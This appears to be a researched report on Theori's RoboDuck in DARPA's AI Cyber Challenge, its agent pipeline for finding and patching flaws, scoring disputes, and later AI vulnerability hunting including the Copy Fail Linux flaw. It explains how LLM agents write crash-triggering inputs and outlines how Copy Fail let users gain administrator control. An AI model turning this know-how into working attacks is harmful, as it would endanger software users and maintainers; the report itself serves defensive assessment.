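# What Theori's AI Cyber Challenge results show about AI capabilities in cybersecurity

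## The contest and the system Theori entered

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a contest for cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find and repair security flaws in other software without human help. DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. DARPA's earlier contest for such systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, used simplified programs in an artificial test environment. In AIxCC, the systems worked on the source code of real open-source projects, and teams could use large language models to build them. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025.

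Theori, a security firm with staff in the United States and South Korea, took third place and a $1.5 million prize with its system, RoboDuck. The result comes up in debates about AI risk because RoboDuck relied on general-purpose language models for almost every step, and because attackers also begin by finding a flaw and writing an input that triggers it. But in DARPA's announcement of the results, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the agency's director said the technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge".

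### The task

The organisers drew their material from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes important open-source projects. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see which ones make it fail. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs into one part of the larger program, and someone has to write that harness and get the whole project to compile. OSS-Fuzz projects already have working harnesses and build tools, so every scored task in AIxCC came with them, which gave competitors a large head start. Theori says building an arbitrary project is difficult in general, and that only the existing OSS-Fuzz packaging made it manageable.

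*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies the final using the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. It counts 48 scored tasks from 24 projects, 14 written in C and 10 in Java. The projects range from the image library libexif, with about 16,000 lines of code, to the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million. The organisers added 63 synthetic vulnerabilities to the projects, mostly written by hand and modelled on old flaws, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. Real flaws already in the code also counted.

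Sixteen of the tasks were "full" tasks, in which a system had 12 hours to search a whole codebase. The other 32 were "delta" tasks, in which the system received a codebase and one proposed change to it, and had six hours to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the example of a change to a configuration setting that exposes an old flaw by switching on the code that contains it. Delta tasks greatly narrow the search. The changes that contained planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long.

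The scored round lasted about 143 hours. DARPA cut off the teams' access to their own systems at the start, so nobody could restart a crashed component or steer a search. On the internet, the systems could reach only the contest's servers, approved commercial language models and whatever they needed to build the projects. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits to spend, and anything a system submitted after exhausting either budget earned no points. The teams had three unscored practice rounds beforehand, with different tasks, to find and fix problems.

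To claim a flaw, a system had to submit a proof of vulnerability, which is a file of input bytes that reliably makes the program fail when the harness feeds it in. DARPA defined a scorable vulnerability as one that "enables a harness-reachable crash". This definition lets a computer check every claim, which a contest without human players more or less requires. It is also narrow, because no AIxCC system had to produce a working attack, which must do something useful to the attacker after the program misbehaves. "Crash" covers more than memory errors, though, since the test tools for Java also flag inputs that make a program open a file outside its permitted folder or run an unintended command. Some of the flaws that scored were of doubtful importance. Theori says that one flaw it proved, in a test run on the file-reading tool Apache Tika, was not necessarily relevant to security but would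 still have earned points.

### How the points worked

A proof of vulnerability was worth 2 points, a patch 6, and a correct verdict on a bug report 1. The organisers sent out 13 bug reports during the round, five of them deliberately wrong. The points for a submission fell linearly from full value at the start of a task to half at the deadline. A patch submitted three hours into a six-hour delta task therefore earned 4.5 points, while one submitted three hours into a 12-hour full task earned 5.25.

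Systems could also submit a bundle, which identified a proof, patch and bug report as concerning the same flaw. Correctly pairing a proof with a patch added half of their combined score, up to 4 points, and links to a bug report could raise the bundle's value to 7. If any link was wrong, the system lost the points the bundle would have added. At full speed, a flaw without a bug report was worth at most 12 points, of which the proof itself earned 2. AIxCC was therefore in large part a contest in repair, which is easy to overlook when its scores are used as evidence about hacking.

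Patches had to leave the program's normal functions intact, and the organisers tested them against their own proofs and those from every team. A system could submit a patch without proof of the flaw. Such a guess might earn 6 points, but a multiplier reduced the scores of teams whose submissions were often wrong.

### RoboDuck, step by step

Theori (2025) calls its design "LLM-first" (LLM stands for large language model). The firm knew the older methods well, and some of its members had been on the team that won the Cyber Grand Challenge. It chose language models partly because the system would improve "for free" as the models did. Most of RoboDuck consists of agents, which are language models that repeatedly plan, call a tool and read the result.

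RoboDuck first collects candidate flaws from several sources. For C projects it runs Infer, a conventional static analyser, which examines code without running it and flags any operation it cannot prove safe. Under Theori's criteria, about 99.9% of these flags were false alarms. RoboDuck also uses language models to find candidates. On a full task, the code is too large for an agent to explore, so RoboDuck asks the models single questions about either one function or a large chunk of related files. On a delta task, two agents read the change, which produces far fewer false alarms. Fuzzers run at the same time, and when one crashes the program, an agent writes a description of the crash and adds it to the same queue of candidates.

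The queue can hold tens of thousands of reports, most of them wrong, so RoboDuck filters them in two stages. In the first, a language model labels each report with a single word, "likely" or "unlikely". RoboDuck turns the probabilities the model gave to each word into a score between 0 and 1, averaged over several tries. This costs around $0.001 per report. Only the top-scoring 20% of reports go on to the second stage, or fewer if the task's budget runs out first. There, an agent with tools for browsing the code investigates each report and either rejects it or fills in the details, which costs about $0.50 per report.

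For 10,000 reports, scoring them all and reviewing the best 2,000 would cost $10 and $1,000 respectively, compared with $5,000 for sending every report to the agent. The $50,000 of credits for 48 tasks came to about $1,040 per task. Even with the filter, the system would use nearly all of that before it had written a single triggering input, which helps to explain the budget cap. In practice RoboDuck spent much less, about $11,500 on models over the whole round by Zhang and colleagues' count, though two thirds of the tasks were deltas and the system ran into trouble partway through. The filter also misses real flaws that score badly in the first stage, unless the system finds them by another route.

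For the reports that survive, RoboDuck tries to write an input that triggers the flaw. An agent first writes an "input encoder", a short Python function that turns meaningful values, such as a username and a password, into the exact bytes that the harness expects. The agent checks with a debugger that a test value arrives in the right variable, and the system reuses the encoder for every later attempt on the same harness. Another agent then writes an input, runs it and, if the program does not crash, asks helper agents why. Three copies of this agent run at once on different models (Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3), and all stop at the first crash. Failed inputs go to the fuzzers as starting material, and a fuzzer sometimes found the crash before the agents did.

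Much of the engineering went into keeping these agents on task. *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) explains why Theori gave most of them a few narrow tools, such as one that fetches the definition of a named function, instead of a general command line. An agent with a command line might search the Linux source code for "main" and get back nine megabytes of text, far more than it can take in at once.

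The logs in Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) show every stage of the system working on FreeRDP, an open-source remote desktop program used in a practice round. The organisers had hidden a backdoor there in deliberately scrambled code and expected it to be hard to trigger. A language model flagged the backdoor, and the scoring step, which cost $0.004, gave it the maximum score. The review cost about $0.80 and listed the header bytes an input would need. The next agent made the program crash.

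A second flaw in FreeRDP is better evidence, because nobody had planted it. Infer had reported a possible integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too large for the space reserved for it, with little more than a function and a line number. To reach the flaw, the agent had to construct a valid connection message for the remote desktop protocol. Its early attempts failed, a debugging agent traced the failure to a missing protocol identifier, and after 40 minutes and about $4.25 the input worked. Theori's own fuzzers had never found this flaw, despite running for many hours on many processor cores. But Theori chose which logs to show, and it says that across its test runs the system spotted the overflow several times but rarely triggered it. Failed attempts were also expensive, and the full set of attempts on a single project could cost hundreds of dollars.

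To save time, RoboDuck writes patches and crash-triggering inputs in parallel. An agent edits the code, and when RoboDuck has a proof for the same flaw, it reruns that proof against the patched program. If the program still crashes, the agent starts over with the failing input as a test. This happened in a practice run on the database engine SQLite, where the first patch, written before any proof existed, was incomplete. If no proof appears, RoboDuck can still submit the patch, but only after waiting at least 45 minutes and only if its proof-backed patches are doing well. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison of the seven teams based on interviews before the results, puts the limit at two such speculative patches for every confirmed one.

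### How the other finalists differed

The winner, Team Atlanta, built its system, Atlantis, as an ensemble, including any component that found flaws the others missed. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes fuzzers, static analysis, language models and symbolic execution, a technique that treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that lead down a chosen path in the code. For repairs, Atlantis had eight patching agents and stopped when one produced a valid fix. RoboDuck had one main pipeline from report to patch, with fuzzing as a backup.

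Trail of Bits, a New York security firm that came second with a system named Buttercup, took nearly the opposite approach to Theori's. Its engineers broke the task into fixed workflows and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. They avoided the expensive reasoning models because they thought a mid-range model could do the job if the problem was broken down well enough. In a typical use, a model wrote a small Python program whose output gave the fuzzer a better starting point. Trail of Bits also never submitted a patch without a proof.

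Theori went further and wrote that no other team had chosen to use language models "to directly craft POVs" (proofs of vulnerability). This is wrong, or at least badly overstated. Zhang and colleagues list proof-generating agents in five of the seven systems, those of Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori, Shellphish (a team based at Arizona State University) and All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain (based at Texas A&M). Some of the study's authors belonged to two of those rival teams, so they had an interest in the question, but at least two experts reviewed each system's code, and other sources support the finding. Team Atlanta's report on its system, Atlantis, has a section on using a language model to generate proofs for Java and another on agents that write input files. Trail of Bits, which had not seen the code, reported that Fuzzing Brain produced about 90% of its proofs by direct AI reasoning.

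Fuzzing Brain is also hard to reconcile with Theori's narrower claim that RoboDuck alone had a full pipeline to a proof without fuzzing or symbolic execution. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to pick out candidate flaws and then write inputs for them, with ordinary fuzzing alongside. Theori published its statement on the day of the results, when only four of the seven teams had released their code, so it may not have known this. RoboDuck still differs in degree, as Zhang and colleagues call it the most agentic of the seven designs. The correction strengthens the evidence about what AI can do, because if five teams with quite different designs all built agents to write triggering inputs, the ability probably owes more to the language models of mid-2025, and to a good deal of engineering around them, than to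 anything specific to Theori.

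## What the scored final measured

Together, the seven finalists found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43, which is 68% of all 63 and 80% of the 54 they found. DARPA mistakenly describes the 68% as a share "of the vulnerabilities identified".

Many accounts instead say that 77% of the planted flaws were found and 61% were patched. Those figures date from the award ceremony, where the contest's manager, Andrew Carney, put the number of planted flaws at 70 (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised both rates because the numbers found and patched stayed the same.

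All these figures combine the results of seven systems, so a flaw counts as found if any of them found it. Individual systems did much worse. Trail of Bits (2025) reported that its second-placed system found 28 flaws and patched 19. The submission records in Zhang and colleagues imply 43 correct, non-duplicate proofs for Team Atlanta and 34 for Theori. Those counts may include some real flaws as well as planted ones, so Team Atlanta, the winner, found at most 68% of the planted flaws, and Theori at most 54%.

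DARPA also compares the final with the 2024 semifinal, in which the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). The average time to a patch fell from two hours in the semifinal to 45 minutes in the final. The systems surely improved, but the test changed too. The semifinal used five projects, confined the systems to a restrictive sandbox and gave no credit for a patch unless the same team had also proved the flaw. The final used 24 projects and dropped both restrictions, so nobody can say how much of the improvement in results came from better models.

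### The result in the International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment for governments written with guidance from over 100 experts, brought the 77% to a much larger audience. It gives the result three times in different words. In the executive summary, "an AI agent" found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". The key points of the section on cyberattacks add that the agent's 77% in "one premier cyber competition" put it "in the top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams". The main text does name AIxCC, and credits a single system with finding 77% of the flaws "introduced by the competition organisers".

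The 77% is DARPA's original figure, 54 out of 70, for all seven systems combined. No finalist had more than 43 correct proofs. The software was real, but the organisers had inserted the flaws, a fact the executive summary omits.

The top-5% ranking cannot come from AIxCC, since only 42 teams entered. It must come from a different event, in which human teams competed, but the key points neither name that event nor cite a source for it. The press release carried in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* gives the top-5% placing without the 77%, which suggests that the key points merged two separate results.

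Later summaries have repeated the merged version. ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats for Cyber, IG, and eDiscovery* (2026) attributes both claims to the AIxCC final, and Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review* reports them as one result. Readers of either would think a single program beats nearly all human hackers at finding flaws. AIxCC had no human competitors, so its results can't show how AI compares with people.

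### Why Theori came third

Theori finished with 210.7 points, just behind Trail of Bits on 219.4 and far behind Team Atlanta on 392.8. The table combines the scores from Carney with each team's spending on language models. Only the scores in the "Total" column include accuracy penalties.

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Bug reports | Bundles | Accuracy penalty | Total | Spent on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
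| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | −0.4 | 392.8 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | −0.6 | 219.4 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 | $11,500 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | −13.5 | 153.7 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | −0.3 | 105.0 | $1,100 |
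| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | −1.1 | 9.6 | $600 |

Theori trailed the winner by 182 points, of which only 22 came from proofs of vulnerability and 144 came from patches and bundles. The sixth-placed team, 42-b3yond-6ug, had the second-highest score for proofs but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code.

The accuracy penalty decided second place. For each task, the organisers multiplied a system's points by

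1 − (1 − r)^4

where r is the share of its submissions on that task that were accurate. Suppose a system earns 20 points on a task. If nine in ten of its submissions are accurate, it keeps 19.998 of them. At one in two it keeps 18.75, and at one in five only 11.8. The organisers wanted to leave room for experiment while making it costly to flood the developers of a project with bad reports.

Theori lost 16.3 points this way, more than any other team, although Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse lost larger shares of their scores. Without the penalty, Theori would have scored 227.0 points and finished second, winning another $1.5 million. A more careful RoboDuck might still not have come second, because a stricter filter might also have held back some submissions that scored.

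Only 31.7% of Theori's patches counted as accurate, against 83.8% for Team Atlanta and 79.2% for Trail of Bits, but under the rules a working patch could still count as inaccurate. The organisers picked the smallest set of patches that covered all the proven flaws and counted any patch outside that set as inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues trace most of Theori's errors to bursts of submissions on a few tasks, and suspect that RoboDuck generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Some of the "inaccurate" patches were therefore probably good repairs of flaws that RoboDuck had already fixed.

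The organisers released the tasks in seven phases, and RoboDuck stopped scoring after the fourth. The probable trigger was a third-phase Wireshark task whose compiled test programs needed about a terabyte of disk space. According to Theori's logs, its system was also still working on first-phase projects during the third phase, which suggests it was not cleaning up after finished tasks. Trail of Bits stalled at about the same time, while Team Atlanta scored in every phase. The teams uploaded only part of their logs, so these explanations are informed guesses, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability accounts for most of the gap in scores. If they are right, Theori's total understates what its methods could do.

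Theori came first in one category, proofs in Java code, with 31.6 points after penalties, ahead of Fuzzing Brain with 29.7 and Team Atlanta with 27.0. This lead is weak evidence of greater skill with Java, because Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every task from Apache POI, a library for reading Office documents, and those tasks contained seven of the 23 flaws planted in Java code.

### How much ordinary tools could have done

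A score of 54 out of 63 is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the flaws were. In a re-analysis first released in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured this by trying simpler tools on the same flaws. To look for the flaws, they ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel, with shared test inputs and no language model. To repair them, they used two coding agents: Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, and MultiRetrieval, one of the patching agents in Team Atlanta's ensemble.

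Under ideal conditions, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws. The finalists found 54, including 22 that the fuzzers missed, so about 32 of their finds were within reach of fuzzing, which uses no AI model. The organisers deliberately made most of the flaws in a few projects easy to find, because they wanted those tasks to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. In one such project, shadowsocks-libev, the five planted flaws are the same mistake repeated in one large function.

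The other 22 are the best evidence in the final that language models added something. Some lay behind complicated file formats, such as a PDF with an embedded form, which random changes to an input will almost never produce. Others required an input that would decompress correctly or match a particular text pattern. A model can read the code, work out what input it requires and write a short program to build it. Fuzzing Brain's results support this explanation, because its system used only language models and plain parallel fuzzing, and it found several flaws that the fuzzers alone had missed.

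Of the 22 flaws that the finalists found and fuzzing missed, 15 were in delta tasks, where the system knew which change to examine. Only seven were among the 33 flaws planted in the full tasks. The 22 included 14 of the 23 Java flaws but just eight of the 40 in C. The final therefore gives good evidence that the systems of 2025 could inspect a known change and prove that it was dangerous, but much weaker evidence that they could search a large, unfamiliar codebase better than existing tools.

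The finalists also missed flaws for mundane reasons. One planted flaw in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, crashed the program only on the second run, so finalists that tested each input once discarded valid proofs of the flaw. A few flaws seemed too hard for the models themselves. Two in the download tool curl required exact cryptographic calculations, which the models kept getting wrong.

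For repair, the two coding agents started with the inputs that triggered the flaws, so they did not have to find the flaws themselves. MultiRetrieval correctly fixed 31 of the 63 flaws and Claude Code fixed 33; together they fixed 36 different flaws. The finalists fixed 16 that neither agent could, and the agents fixed nine that no finalist had. As with discovery, a simpler tool could handle many of the flaws, though here that tool was itself built on a language model.

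The more worrying finding is that many patches passed every automatic check but were wrong. Human experts reviewed the 53 Claude Code patches that passed and found 20 wrong. For MultiRetrieval, 26 of 57 were wrong. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. In other cases, an agent dealt with an infinite loop by simply capping the number of repetitions. By the automatic checks alone, Claude Code repaired 84% of the flaws, but the rate fell to 52% after expert review.

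The finalists' patches had to withstand every team's proofs, a tougher test than a developer would normally have. Zhang and colleagues still found the same kinds of error in the patches, mostly at lower rates, so DARPA's count of 43 patched flaws may be somewhat too high.

Members of Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse helped write the study, as did people from Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped to organise the contest. Nobody from Theori did, though every team could review the passages about itself. The study's explanation of why RoboDuck stalled, and its description of RoboDuck's strategy as too aggressive, are therefore judgements by rivals. The counts of flaws found and fixed are harder to slant, and they do not especially flatter the systems of the teams that helped write the study.

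### What the $152 paid for

DARPA put the average cost at "about $152" per competition task. It noted that bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws, range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison suggests that AI can find a new vulnerability for around $150.

The arithmetic rules this out. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and models during the scored round, which is about $7,500 for each of the 48 scored tasks, or a little over $1,000 for each team's attempt at each task. Carney explains the difference by labelling the $152 as the cost per "task success", which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle. A single flaw could therefore yield several successes for each of the seven teams.

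Even that doesn't bring the average down to $152, which implies roughly 2,360 successes. The records in Zhang and colleagues' paper contain only about 430 accurate submissions once duplicates are removed, which would make the average more than $800. DARPA probably counted duplicates. Lacrosse alone produced over 1,200 proofs of one flaw after its main scheduling machine ran out of memory, and if DARPA counted those, they would make up about half the total.

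A more useful figure is each system's spending, including whatever it spent on patches, divided by the number of distinct flaws it proved. This comes to about $940 for Theori, $1,400 for Trail of Bits and $2,400 for Team Atlanta. Theori's system was the cheapest of the seven per flaw patched, at roughly $1,600. These amounts are still low for skilled work, but they exclude the organisers' labour in preparing the projects and the cost of development, for which each finalist had received $2 million. Most tasks also used code in which somebody had just planted a flaw. In mature software, a search may find nothing, so the cost of finding a new flaw has to include the failed searches.

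### Limits built into the design

The organisers also sent out five tasks without a harness but did not score them. The results therefore cannot show whether the systems could have prepared a project for testing by themselves, as an attacker or maintainer has to when starting with unfamiliar software.

Planting flaws gave the organisers the known total they needed to calculate a success rate, but the 86% applies only to the flaws they chose to plant. Nobody knows how many real flaws Wireshark or curl contains, or how closely those resemble the planted ones. A few of the planted flaws were backdoors in the style of a hacking competition, marked with the word "flag", and a system only had to delete them to repair them.

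The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described AIxCC systems as capable of "finding, exploiting, and fixing" vulnerabilities, but the contest required no exploitation beyond causing a crash. Turning a crash into control of a computer can take much longer than finding the crash, and modern defences often make it impossible. The final produced no data on how many of the 54 flaws would have allowed an attacker to take control.

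The scores also cannot separate what the language models contributed from what the engineers did. Each team combined its own choice of models with its own tools, and no team ran the same system with both a stronger and a weaker model. Comparisons between teams give mixed evidence. The 22 flaws that fuzzing missed suggest that the models mattered a great deal. But 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and spent only $1,100 on models, scored higher for proofs than Theori, which spent ten times as much. That difference is partly due to disk space, since 42-b3yond-6ug kept running while RoboDuck stalled. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future organisers enter their own baseline systems and record enough of each system's intermediate work to show why it succeeded or failed.

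## Flaws found in software in use

Finding planted flaws can show what a system can do, but only finding real ones makes anybody safer. Results on real flaws are also much harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many exist in a given program, and whoever runs the search usually decides where to look and which results to announce.

### Real flaws from the final and the hunt that followed

Eight of the final's 48 scored tasks contained no planted flaw, according to Zhang and colleagues, and served only as places to look for zero-days, which are real flaws unknown to a program's maintainers. When DARPA announced the results, it said the systems had found 18 real flaws, six in C code and 12 in Java, and had written 11 patches for real flaws. Maintainers had found and fixed one of the C flaws in parallel.

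Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 zero-days in 10 projects, 12 of them patched. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges security work for open-source projects, and the security firm Ada Logics handled the disclosures and counted 27. Ada Logics reproduced each crash before anyone contacted a maintainer. The count most likely rose because DARPA published its figure before this checking was finished. A few of the 63 "planted" flaws were actually zero-days that the organisers had come across beforehand.

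Not all the flaws that Ada Logics could reproduce mattered. Woeste explains in *Hack to the Future*, OSTIF's account of the work, that some projects had already fixed the code by the time the engineers got to it. Google's OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the flaws. Others were not what the project treats as a security problem. The developers of Apache POI, for example, warn users to expect any kind of error when the library opens a document, so an input that only causes an error there is not a vulnerability. Woeste does not say how many of the 27 remained after these exclusions.

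After the final, DARPA offered the seven finalists another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. Teams proposed their own targets, and DARPA reviewed the proposals and tracked how the teams dealt with maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by the time the effort ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database programs SQLite and Redis, and DARPA had paid out $830,000. That is exactly $10,000 per flaw, although the stated limit was $10,000 per project for each team. Payments could reach that total only if several teams were paid for many of the same projects, or if the limit worked differently in practice.

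The finalists' later tallies give some idea of how many of the flaws found get fixed. Fuzzing Brain lists 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Woeste credits Team Atlanta with 25 flaws in 16 projects, of which nine have been fixed and eight more confirmed. Some of these probably overlap with the 83. For unconfirmed flaws, the tallies do not separate false alarms from reports that no one has read yet.

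### Theori's record with Xint

Theori turned its contest work into a commercial product, Xint. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at the firm, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had found flaws in three databases (Redis, PostgreSQL and MariaDB), the Python programming language, Linux, and XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems.

The three databases were also targets at Zero Day Cloud, a 2025 hacking contest run by the cloud security firm Wiz. Xint's *Copy Fail*, a promotional page, says the product swept the database category with "Zero human intervention". This probably describes only the search. *Xint's False Positive Rate* (Leano, 2026) says the winning PostgreSQL flaw came from a scan of nearly a million lines of code. The scan flagged 27 possible vulnerabilities as severe, of which six were false alarms. Under the method it describes, Theori's researchers check for false alarms by trying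 to trigger each flaw themselves.

The same article gives results for two other programs. Three of the 17 findings rated critical in the encryption library OpenSSL were false alarms, as were four of the 21 most severe findings in the document processor Ghostscript. Across the three scans, 13 of the 65 findings tested (20%) were false alarms, which is very good for this kind of tool. But the researchers tested only the findings that Xint had ranked highest, leaving 394 of the 411 OpenSSL findings unchecked. Leano admits that the error rate may differ among less severe findings, yet by September *Finding Bugs Isn't Enough* (Leano, 2026) was claiming a rate below 25% "for all findings as a whole", which the published tests do not support.

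As part of DARPA's follow-up hunt, Theori scanned OpenSSL's 600,000 lines in under six hours and proved 14 of the 17 critical findings. It reported only one, a memory error that might let an attacker run code, to spare the maintainers' time, according to *Working With DARPA to Secure Open Source Infrastructure* (Leano, 2026). Many of the other 13 could probably cause a crash but little else, since withholding truly critical flaws would be hard to defend. If so, Xint's severity ratings are less reliable than its ability to find errors. Either way, a team may report far fewer flaws than it has found.

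In September 2026 DARPA selected Xint to study messaging apps used by the US military. For its application, the firm scanned the Android version of the encrypted messenger Signal for an hour and found three flaws that crashed the app. Signal's developers have since patched them. Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026), a company press release, does not claim that any of the flaws exposed messages. The selection shows that DARPA wanted to keep working with the firm, but the research had not yet produced results.

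Two months later, Xint announced five flaws in nginx, the web server behind roughly a third of all websites. *It’s NGINX’s turn to cause vulnpocalypse headaches* (Otto, 2026) reported that each came with a working exploit, and that one could be combined with a Linux flaw to take over the whole machine. These flaws were far more serious than the Signal crashes. According to *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in NGINX* (Ohfeld and Schwartz, 2026), researchers at Wiz, Rapid7 and two other organisations independently discovered two of the five, one of which had been in the code since 2015. Five groups probably found the same old flaw at about the same time because tools had generally improved, though they may all have started looking in the same place.

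### What the AI did in Copy Fail

Theori's best-known find is Copy Fail, a Linux flaw disclosed in April 2026 that let any ordinary user take full control of a machine. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory to avoid rereading them from disk. A user who could read a file but not change it could still pass part of the copy in memory to the kernel's encryption functions. One of those functions used a few bytes beyond the end of its output as scratch space, and under the right conditions those bytes belonged to the copy. An attacker could therefore overwrite four chosen bytes at a time in the copy of a program that runs with administrator rights, then start the program.

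The flaw came from three changes to Linux, made in 2011, 2015 and 2017, each reasonable on its own. Triggering it doesn't cause a crash, so it would probably not have counted in AIxCC, where flaws in C code had to produce one.

Im (2026), in *Copy Fail*, explains unusually clearly who did what. Taeyang Lee, a Theori researcher, had already studied this part of Linux for an earlier hacking competition. He noticed that a system call named splice could feed files from memory into the encryption code and suspected that this was a neglected source of flaws. In a short written prompt, Theori's staff then told Xint about Lee's observation and asked it to examine everything in the encryption code that an ordinary program could reach. The scan finished about an hour later with the Copy Fail flaw at the top of its list.

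So a person chose the target and supplied the idea, and the AI found the one function among many where the idea led to a real vulnerability. The AI's search is valuable because doing it by hand means reading a lot of tedious code. Im does not report a scan without the hint, which would have shown how much the hint mattered. Im also does not say whether a person or the AI wrote the 732-byte attack script. The credit on the promotional page, "Found by Xint Code", omits Lee's contribution.

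### Big Sleep and Claude Mythos Preview

Google's Big Sleep is a collaboration between Project Zero, the company's team that hunts for zero-days, and Google DeepMind. It grew out of Naptime, a 2024 Project Zero project. At the AIxCC semifinal in August 2024, Team Atlanta's system found a real but minor flaw in SQLite, which prompted Google's researchers to test whether their own agent could find a more serious one. They gave it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for similar mistakes that remained unfixed. In October it found a memory error that an attacker might have been able to exploit. SQLite's developers fixed the error the same day, before it reached an official release.

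This search also started with a strong hint, much like a delta task in the final. In August 2025, Google announced the first batch of 20 flaws found by Big Sleep, mostly in open-source software such as the media tools FFmpeg and ImageMagick. Google said that the agent found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and that an expert reviewed each report before Google sent it.

Anthropic made much larger claims for Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model announced in April 2026. The company said the model had found thousands of severe flaws, some of them decades old, and declined to release it publicly because of its capabilities. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 severe flaws in open-source software, by Anthropic's count as relayed by AWS. Anthropic also reported that finding a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD took about a thousand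 runs and cost just under $20,000, although the run that found it cost less than $50.

The best outside evidence comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, nearly 20 times its 2025 average of 21.5 a month. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with 271 of the flaws fixed in a single release that month. The rest of the increase cannot all be attributed to the model, because the 423 includes bugs from every source. The total also doesn't show how many of the bugs an attacker could have used, and Mozilla had early access to the model through a partnership with Anthropic. Still, its engineers had to write and ship the fixes, and they had little reason to do that for hundreds of false reports.

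| Search | Who chose the targets | Who checked the findings | Published failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's follow-up hunt | The teams, with DARPA's review | The teams and maintainers | None |
| Xint | Theori and its customers | Theori's researchers, then maintainers | False alarms among top-ranked findings in three scans |
| Big Sleep | Google | Google's experts, then maintainers | No overall failure rate |
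| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, and Mozilla for Firefox | Anthropic's reviewers and contractors, and Mozilla for Firefox | Some costs of unsuccessful runs, but no overall failure rate |

Nighswander was unimpressed by the excitement over Mythos Preview. "It's very cool," he told Cybersecurity Dive, but "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now." He is right about the kind of work involved, because the finalists had by then spent months finding real flaws in major software. RoboDuck was already writing inputs that triggered flaws in mid-2025.

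Seven teams found 83 flaws in about seven months, while Mozilla credited one model with 271 in one browser release. The comparison is not entirely fair, since DARPA's prize rules rewarded breadth over searching one project exhaustively, and a team that reports to overworked volunteers has good reason to hold back, as Theori did with OpenSSL. Mozilla could search its own code and assign its own staff to the results. Even so, the gap is large enough that the model probably contributed something new. Theori's own marketing supports this view. In September, Leano wrote that finding bugs had become "nearly commoditized" since Anthropic's releases of February and April.

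None of these speakers is neutral. Theori sells a product that has to offer customers more than they would get from a model alone. But it also relies on the model makers, and in October it announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had both selected it for their cyber programmes. Anthropic and Google sell the models. The research director who warned that companies might spend $50,000 or more on Claude and get only trivial bugs works for Trail of Bits, which sells security services and gives away a tool that competes with Theori's.

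### From finding to fixing

Someone still has to read every report, and in open-source projects that person is often a volunteer. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, wrote in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) that one AI tool had recently produced over 600 potential issues in curl's code. Ten weeks after the final, he was still waiting for details of some of the finalists' scans. In January 2026, curl ended its bug bounty after receiving many worthless AI-written reports. Fewer than one in 20 of the reports it received in 2025 turned out to be real.

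Better tools produce fewer false reports but more true ones. Leano says Theori's customers are now "drowning in true positives". Theori sells help with sorting those reports, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim fits what happened at Mozilla. Anthropic reported in April that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Mozilla has paid staff who could work through a backlog, but most open-source projects do not. AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have put $12.5 million into helping maintainers deal with the surge, so some of the money comes from the companies whose models produce the reports.

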